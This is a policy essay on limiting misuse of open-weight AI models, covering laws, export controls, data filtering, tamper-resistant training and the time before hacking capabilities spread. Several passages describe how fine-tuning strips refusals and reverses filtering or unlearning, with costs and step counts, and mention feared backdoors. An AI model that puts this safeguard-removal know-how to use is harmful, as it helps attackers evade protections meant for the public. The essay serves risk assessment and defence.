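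The same measures work better on a closed model. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised pictures of women and girls on the social network X around the end of 2025. On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the chatbot there, but free users could still make the pictures through Grok's website and app. In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store. Such a threat can succeed because xAI can change the model for everyone. If Apple removes an app that runs an open-weight model, the app's owner can offer the same thing on a website, and the model's developer can't prevent it.

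### Laws against undressing tools

By May 2026, 44 US states had passed a total of 63 laws on AI-made sexual images that protect adults as well as children. Ding and colleagues read all of them and found that the vast majority punish the individuals who make, request or share the images. Only five explicitly deal with technology companies. The one federal law on the subject, the Take It Down Act of 2025, requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a report and doesn't cover the tools used to make the images.

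The few laws that do cover tools differ in ways that matter for published weights:

- Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that someone used to make such pictures, if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". It isn't obvious what this means for a developer whose safeguards somebody else trained away.
- Tennessee makes it an offence knowingly to possess, distribute or produce tools designed for making the forbidden material. A purpose-built derivative model could fall under this, while a general model like Stable Diffusion probably wouldn't.
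- Minnesota passed a "Prohibition on Nudification Technology" on 7 May 2026. It forbids the owner of a website, app or other service to let users undress people in pictures, or to do it for them. Ding and colleagues read it as covering services and not the models underneath.

Of the three, only Tennessee's law could make it illegal just to keep an existing copy. Police would have to find the copy first, so the law is likely to affect mainly people who distribute such tools openly. Minnesota's law targets nudifier services, which have to advertise and take payments, so the authorities can find them. Most of their customers don't know how to run a model themselves and depend on the service. The law won't stop someone who runs a model at home, and a service abroad may ignore it unless app stores, payment firms and cloud providers also refuse to deal with that service.

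### Export controls after publication

The legal basis for export controls is unclear even for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic ran on its own systems. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But the rule exempted any model whose weights were already "published", as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains, so a developer could remove a model from the controls by publishing its weights. The department dropped the rule before enforcing it.

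Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The choice of chokepoint matters because several of the measures under discussion in Washington would act on something other than the published file.

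Governments could restrict access to the chips needed to run a model, which could matter if the model is very large. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department in July for strict controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, Semafor reported. By the rule of thumb that Solaiman and colleagues use, running Kimi K3 at two bytes per parameter would take 6.7 terabytes of memory, or 84 high-end chips costing about $2.1 million. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 21 chips and roughly $525,000. A group without such chips would have to rent them, and the owner could refuse. Chip controls would not help with the image models on Civitai, which run on a gaming computer. They would also restrict the use of other models that run on the same chips, including those that defenders use.

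Governments could also target the companies that run Chinese models for customers. According to the legal site Lawfare, by September the debate had turned to making firms liable for hosting such models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions were "on the table". Restricting hosts would affect far more users than a ban on downloading, because few people own 21 high-end chips to run a model themselves. But customers could move to hosts outside American control, and a criminal group that wants a hacking tool has good reason to do so. Making access harder therefore works less well here than it does with teenagers and nudifiers.

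Washington could also act against the developers. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to them. He added that Beijing was apparently considering limits on exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Either step might delay the next model or keep it closed, but would not affect Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

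Some critics oppose all export controls on open models. An essay on the law and policy site Just Security argues that such controls would do little about domestic misuse and would destroy open access by forcing developers to check every customer's identity. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, wants to keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. That is a good argument against controlling the weights, but a weaker one against controlling a few large hosts, since a hospital's security team could still download and run a small model itself.

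### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government may do about publication. It doesn't limit private companies, so Civitai and Hugging Face can delete any model they like. But a federal order to delete a model could be challenged under the amendment, as could a rule requiring developers to get a licence before they publish.

EFF, a digital rights group, opposes such restrictions, citing its fights over encryption in the 1990s. At that time, the government required permission to export encryption software. EFF challenged the controls and helped establish that "code is speech", because programmers use code to share ideas and knowledge as well as to operate machines. It argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns.

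The comparison with source code is imperfect, because programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, whereas nobody writes weights by hand and hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them. But researchers do study weights and share them with colleagues, and a file can help people communicate even if they can't read it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. That seems sensible, since a court might strike down a system without them in the first lawsuit.

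Once a model is public, ordering its removal probably carries the most legal risk and brings the least benefit, since such an order looks most like censorship and existing copies would keep running. Rules for commercial nudifier services are easier to defend as rules about conduct, and they can be enforced without finding the copies. The government has even more freedom when it decides what to buy.

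### Barring Chinese models from federal work

In April 2026 two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). In July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, conceding that the models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

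The chairs published their conclusions on 20 November. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models as a replacement, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also warn that companies would need years to remove the Chinese models later. Moolenaar had already co-sponsored a narrower bill in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies themselves from buying or using such models without special approval, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

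An essay in Just Security objects that a prohibition can't recall weights once a company has downloaded them. This is a good argument against the general ban that parts of the administration were considering in July, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), but a much weaker one against the chairs' proposal. The chairs worry mainly about what a Chinese model might do inside an important American system, and Cotton likewise warns of hidden "backdoors" that an audit might miss. If that is the danger, the systems at risk are those that run the model, and a copy on a hobbyist's laptop doesn't threaten a power station. A contractor can keep its copy and still remove the model from its federal work, and it has a reason to do so because it could otherwise lose its contract. The rule would also protect systems that have never used a Chinese model, and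 if the chairs are right about the cost of removal, starting sooner would protect more of them.

The chairs' worries about surveillance and the exposure of sensitive data apply much less to open-weight models than to an app that a Chinese company runs itself, because other companies can run the models on American servers without sending their customers' data to the developer. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Airbnb said that it used a limited number of Chinese models, and only through approved US providers.

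A purchasing ban does almost nothing against misuse, because hackers don't seek federal contracts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point about bans on business use in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He says his primary concern is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, and that whether American businesses use its models is irrelevant to that. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, so Amodei gave up a possible advantage by opposing a ban. But Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

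The disruption to business depends on how far the rule extends. Chinese models recently received 46% of the requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that routes users' prompts to many different models, against 36% for American ones, according to a CNBC analysis cited by Notebookcheck. A rule that covered only federal contracts would leave most of this use untouched. A rule for "sensitive infrastructure" could cover a few control rooms or every hospital and bank in the country, depending on how the term is defined. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other technology companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

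Derivative models make it harder to define what a ban on Chinese models covers. Cursor's maker built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a Chinese model, so a contractor whose programmers use Cursor might be using a Chinese model without having chosen one. The government would have to decide whether a derivative still counts as Chinese after an American company has trained it further. Counting derivatives would require contractors to know what every model in every product they buy was built from, but if derivatives were exempt, a supplier could avoid the ban with a little fine-tuning, which might leave a backdoor in place.

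A rule based on test results would avoid the question of ancestry. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that all models, wherever they come from, pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. Officials could apply the same idea to purchasing by testing the finished product. They would first have to build most of the testing system, since the government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press. If Cotton is right that audits give only limited assurance, a product with a backdoor could pass every test, so there would still be a case for excluding models from the most sensitive systems based on their origin.

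## Can the next open-weight release be made safer than the last?

Hosts, app stores and public purchasers can act only once a model is public. Until then, the developer controls everything about it, including the training data, the tests and the decision to publish. But any safeguard the developer adds at this stage will last after release only if it is in the weights.

Many of the safeguards on a commercial chatbot can't be enforced on an open-weight model, because they are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can publish such a program alongside the weights, and careful businesses will use it. But anyone who wants to misuse the model can run it without the program, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

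### Why added safeguards come off

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples, partly to make it refuse dangerous requests. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this later safety training as a "wrapper" over abilities that the model keeps. A model that refuses to discuss a virus may still retain what it learned about that virus in pretraining, and further training can make that knowledge accessible again.

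Tse and colleagues warn that businesses can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by training it on ordinary, harmless data. A hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork, for example, could make the model less safe without noticing. They also cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between what they do with their safeguards and what they can do without them.

Some researchers have tried to erase the knowledge itself after pretraining, which they call "unlearning". So far, their methods seem mostly to hide it. Training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*. Casper and colleagues think that people can undo the safeguards on any model with enough data and training, so a developer can only hope to make this hard. The money, skill and data needed vary a lot between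 methods.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Teaching a model something it never learned should be harder for an attacker than uncovering knowledge it already has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data.

Their filter has two stages. They first had a language model draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program checked every training document against the list. About 92% of documents passed this check. Any document with two or more keywords went to a classifier, trained on some 198,000 examples, which estimated how likely the text was to be dangerous. Documents that scored above a set threshold were dropped. The keyword check is crude but takes very little computing, and the classifier keeps harmless documents that the check flags, such as a school biology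 text that mentions pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the models.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main part of the training they removed every document the keywords flagged, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only in the final phase, and only for one version.

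O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a multiple-choice exam on harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. The exam was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They removed the questions that other models could guess correctly without being given the question, and added a harder format that never shows the model the answers side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

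They then trained the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) on 305 million tokens of this text, while safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, which matters for businesses that adapt a model for harmless purposes.

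But a user can supply the information that filtering removes, and the model can still reason about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract first. A model connected to a search engine could find much of the material itself, although, as O'Brien and colleagues note, so could a person using the same search engine.

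### How much does it cost to undo a filter?

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that training the *Deep Ignorance* models for ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip, or $50 at current rental prices. They put the full cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100, provided the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

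O'Brien and colleagues conceded that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands, but they expect the data to be the real obstacle. The documents and exam they used cost their makers more than $200,000 and cover only harmless knowledge. They suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to assemble a good collection of harmful material, though nobody has measured this.

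Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data left out of training is easy to get. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict things like the effect of a mutation. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Leaving these out made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and hardly affected other predictions. In the largest model, though, predictions about mutations got much worse for the family of viruses that includes HIV and barely changed for the family that includes influenza.

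Training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took between $47 and $79 of computing. The cost rose steeply with model size, which is somewhat reassuring, but it was almost nothing for the smallest models. Anyone can download protein sequences from public databases, so in this case the filter is a weak barrier to anyone with a little training in the field.

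Rathi and Radford (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless page can contain one dangerous sentence. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. Models filtered word by word could still learn to refuse medical questions, which some researchers had doubted.

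Removing only part of the training data on a dangerous subject may not make a model any safer. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a model trained on half the papers on a subject may still learn most of the facts.

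According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for a whole field of science, but not for offensive language or a very narrow topic. They leave open whether it can help with hacking. Removing only the harmful knowledge would be hard, because a model that can't recognise a security flaw can't repair one either. Bengio and colleagues add that good coding is one of the most valuable things a model can do, so developers have little commercial reason to give it up.

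### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training accepts that the model has the knowledge and tries to make it hard to reach. The hope is that stripping out the safeguard would take nearly as much work as training a new model. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing when it meets harmful text. (They left out a better-known method because it was expensive, delicate and had damaged other abilities in earlier tests.)

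Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer the biology questions even when given the abstract, which filtering alone could not achieve. However, ordinary training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the effect of filtering survived it. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, but nothing O'Brien and colleagues tried could withstand an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. They also trained models on false biology, expecting this to make them harder to correct than models that simply lacked the information. It didn't help, and in many cases the models' scores went up.

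A newer idea is to steer dangerous knowledge into one small part of the model during pretraining and remove that part before publication. The developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one on its own servers for approved researchers, which would suit vaccine laboratories. Tse and colleagues note that the technique has worked only at small scale so far.

### Testing the worst version of a model

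Anyone can alter a published model, so a developer who tests it only as released learns little about what determined attackers could do with it. Before publishing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues therefore took the role of attackers. They assumed a skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars that could retrain an existing model but could not build an equally good one from scratch.

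They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed intact. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with other models.

The retrained model improved a good deal in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level of concern, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, then one of the strongest open models.

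In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. Every version scored zero on simulated computer networks unless it was given hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too early, which had little to do with security. OpenAI judged the added risk to be small and published the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it should, since Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rivals in the same way. But their attack on gpt-oss may not have been the strongest possible, as they say that restoring the filtered biology data might have made the model more capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but can't show that it is safe. A worst-case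 test reduces this problem and is much better than counting refusals, but it covers only the attacks the testers thought of, using the training methods available at the time.

The hacking result is especially outdated. A year later, Z.ai took the base model it had used for GLM-5.2 and more than tripled its score on a test of exploiting software flaws solely by training it further.

### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

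Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls because the model had become so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

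Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws (% of tasks) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitGym: exploiting flaws within six hours (tasks solved, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 293 |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws (average score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

The card describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. These accounts can both be true if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and it turned out to be good at exploiting them too. Still, a developer can choose not to run this training, or can keep the resulting model on its own servers.

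During the delay, selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.ai then gave access to users of its own service, and released the weights last. Along with the announcement, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that the model had helped find in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* adds that Z.ai had worked with security teams in China, and that 1,097 of the flaws were of medium to high severity.

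The weights probably came out on 28 August, when the promised two weeks ended, though some reports say 25 August. The identifier of Z.ai's page on Hugging Face, in the site's record for *GLM-5.3*, contains a timestamp from 25 August, but developers can create a page privately and open it later. Anyone can download the weights without approval. By 2 September people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times and a smaller version called Flash 441,348 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The full model later passed 400,000 downloads in a month, and Hugging Face listed 37 compressed copies and three retrained ones.

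The most useful thing the two weeks of testing could have produced was a reason not to release the weights. If the partners had found something alarming, Z.ai could still have kept the weights private, which it can't do now. But Z.ai had already promised to release them in two weeks, which made it awkward to change its mind, and that was a short time to test a model whose abilities had surprised its own developer.

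The delay also gave software maintainers a small head start. To fix every flaw in the ledger within the two weeks, they would have had to fix about 174 a day. Some may have heard earlier, since Z.ai had found the flaws before the announcement. Owners still had to install the fixes, and the ledger can't include flaws that only later users of the model will find.

The refusals that Z.ai added are likely to matter least. They work on the company's own service and may deter casual users of the weights, but they are the kind of safeguard that further training removes. The rule, reported by eWeek, that only vetted partners could use the most sensitive features is also likely to matter little, because Z.ai could enforce it only while no one else had the weights.

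OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their best hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Z.ai's temporary guardrails. It also reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the contrast is fair because registration can protect people for as long as the company maintains it, while a delay protects only those who use it to prepare.

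### Green, yellow and red

Z.ai and Concordia AI later set out how a developer should make such decisions, in the framework by Tse and colleagues. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards or retrains the model to do harm | Publish the weights, with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
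| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and the hosting sites | Release in stages, restrict access to approved users, or offer the model on its own servers while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

To classify a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it and what they could get out of it after retraining, then weighs these factors against society's ability to withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want developers to set the limits lower for open models than for closed ones, because hardly any controls remain after publication. They give no formula and accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, which would leave a company under commercial pressure plenty of room to classify its model as green.

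The yellow zone is the hardest to understand. Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, but after the last stage anyone could have the weights. For that stage to be acceptable, something must have changed since the first. The developer might have built a safeguard that survives retraining, or learned that the model was less dangerous than it feared, or enough people might have patched their software. If none of these happened, the model was as risky on 28 August as on the 14th. The framework does allow for patching, since the same model can be above the limit in a vulnerable society and below it in a better-prepared one. It would be stronger if it required the developer to show what had improved before the weights were released.

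Tse and colleagues concede that a model may move to red only after publication, when it is too late to suspend the release. This could easily happen. GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published in June, shares a base model with August's GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. Starting from those weights, a group with enough money and skill could have done similar training itself. A developer should therefore consider how capable its model might become with next year's training methods, and leave a safety margin for those gains.

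The framework also matches the amount of checking to the strength of the model. Developers should put an open model that exceeds the best closed ones through the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model on a par with the best closed ones should get standardised tests, and one well below them a simpler evaluation. This spares small developers a lot of work. On Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 would fall into different tiers for different skills, because it is level with the best closed models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them.

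According to Tse and colleagues, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and state which uses are prohibited. Stating prohibited uses does little by itself, because restrictions on the original model often disappear when somebody uploads a derivative. The export limits that Beijing was reportedly considering in July would have to apply before a developer uploads the weights.

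### Does a safer model help while the old one is still around?

Even if Z.ai had found a perfect safeguard for GLM-5.3 that no amount of retraining could remove, an attacker could have kept using GLM-5.2, or Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had published in July. A safeguard on a new model does nothing to stop deliberate misuse if an older model is as good.

Z.ai's scores allow a rough test of this. GLM-5.3 scored only 4.5 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 at finding flaws, so a perfect safeguard on GLM-5.3 would have withheld very little there. The gap was larger at exploiting flaws, where GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks within six hours and Kimi K3 solved 70. If GLM-5.3 can solve every task Kimi K3 can, the safeguard would have kept about 60 tasks out of attackers' reach, a little under half of the 130. It would also have denied attackers the cheaper option, because Kimi K3 is nearly four times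 as large and needs far more hardware.

So the objection holds only where the new model adds no capability, which means it can apply to some of a model's capabilities and not others. Closed models aren't quite the same kind of alternative, because their owners can watch for misuse and cut off access. Two of them were much better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws.

A safeguard protects people until somebody else publishes an equally capable model without it, which may take only months. It is more useful if several developers adopt it. If one developer filters its training data and five others don't, the main effect will be that it loses users who want the missing knowledge.

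The objection also matters less for people who aren't trying to misuse a model, since most of them use whichever model comes with their product. A newer model protects them if it keeps its safeguards through ordinary retraining, as the filtered ones did.

For biology, the case for filtering is good even if the gain is modest, because filtering places little burden on honest scientists. They would get a model that knows less about viruses, but a laboratory with its own data can put the knowledge back, which took less than $80 for the protein models. The same low price makes the filter a poor defence against experts. A filter has the best chance of stopping someone with neither the data nor the training.

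Developers have no comparable filter for hacking. They can decide whether to train a model for it, how long to hold back the weights, and whether to publish them at all.

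## How much can be fixed before a capability spreads?

Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders very little time. They usually have months, because the most capable models are closed and it takes that long before anyone can download one as good. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer, which runs from a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models until it is widely available. During the buffer, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

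Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models closed for longer, or researchers can get better at predicting dangerous capabilities so that preparations start sooner. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because companies' tests showed that their models were close to being able to do this.

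### Why access gets harder to restrict

Toner's case for using the buffer depends on distinguishing between restricting the frontier and restricting a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to know who is building the most powerful AI has to watch only the few companies that can afford it. There should still be only a few in five years, because the best models keep getting more expensive to train. But if the government wants to keep terrorists from getting any AI that could help a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year, because the capability needed stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls.

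The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance can fall quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so eventually anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect. Inspectors would intrude on more and more people and still catch fewer of the bomb-makers.

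Whether a measure works therefore depends on its purpose. Toner considers chip export controls a fairly realistic way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

Toner partly agrees with the objection that the frontier matters for misuse too, because defenders with the best model can beat attackers with a weaker one. But a hospital with an excellent model still has to find staff to run it and a quiet night to restart its systems.

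### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues organise what people might do with the time by dividing the path from a new model to its damage into five steps: someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Licences and training filters act on the first two steps. Adaptation, as they define it, takes those two as given and acts on the last three.

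Suppose a gang wants to use an AI model to break into a hospital. Avoidance means making the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements between countries to track down and prosecute such gangs. Defence means making the attempt fail. The hospital can patch its software, teach staff to recognise fraudulent emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files. If the gang gets in anyway, remedies limit the damage. They include backup power, a rehearsed plan for restoring the systems, and compensation that spreads the cost.

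Bernardi and colleagues want governments and companies to continuously assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. They call a society resilient if it does this well, but they don't claim that any particular measure works. This cycle takes time, and they point out that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### How long is the buffer?

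For hacking, defenders seem to have less than a year before a capability spreads. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its first public measurement of that delay in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model to an earlier closed model that performs similarly, then counts the months between their releases.

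AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years in the field, 19 those with three to ten, and eight were for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task.

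The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to plan and carry out the rest by itself. AISI ran each model ten times and counted the steps it completed.

The research group Epoch AI later compared open and closed models on its own index of hacking ability, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports. The results so far are:

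| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind the closed model it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January–September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 |

AISI summarises its figures as a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, separately judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The figure for GLM-5.3 is a reason not to assume that the gap will keep closing, though it comes from a different index.

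Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but $85 would pay for about 70 attempts.

AISI gives several reasons for caution. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It trusts the network result less than the results on short tasks because it has few simulations. The simulations had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completed one might fail against a well-run company. And AISI can't tell from the lag for earlier models how long open developers will take to match the large jump that closed models made in April.

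### Kimi K3 and the models after it

Tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gave an early indication. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of writing attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives overall scores on that test of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the best American models.

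But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten tries. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, and Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. So the ability to finish the attack at all took less than four months to reach an open model. The ability to finish it reliably, as a later version of Mythos Preview did in six of ten tries, took longer. An attacker who doesn't mind failing nine times has a shorter wait than the averages suggest, although in a real network the failures might alert somebody.

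The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because of how it was trained. An American official has accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have taught Kimi K3 a lot about programming and little about hacking. This is speculation, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that open models have trailed by only four months in general ability since January 2026, less than GLM-5.3's lag in hacking. If the explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model can lengthen the buffer by keeping its hacking skills out of competitors' training data.

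Developers of open-weight models can also lengthen the time before a capability spreads. In October, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Early benchmark figures suggested that the model might still be better than GLM-5.3 at some hacking tasks.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

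Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Mythos Preview to the public, because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The project is the best available test of what defenders do with the time before a capability spreads, because the capability, the head start and many of the repairs are on record.

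Finding flaws turned out to be easy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

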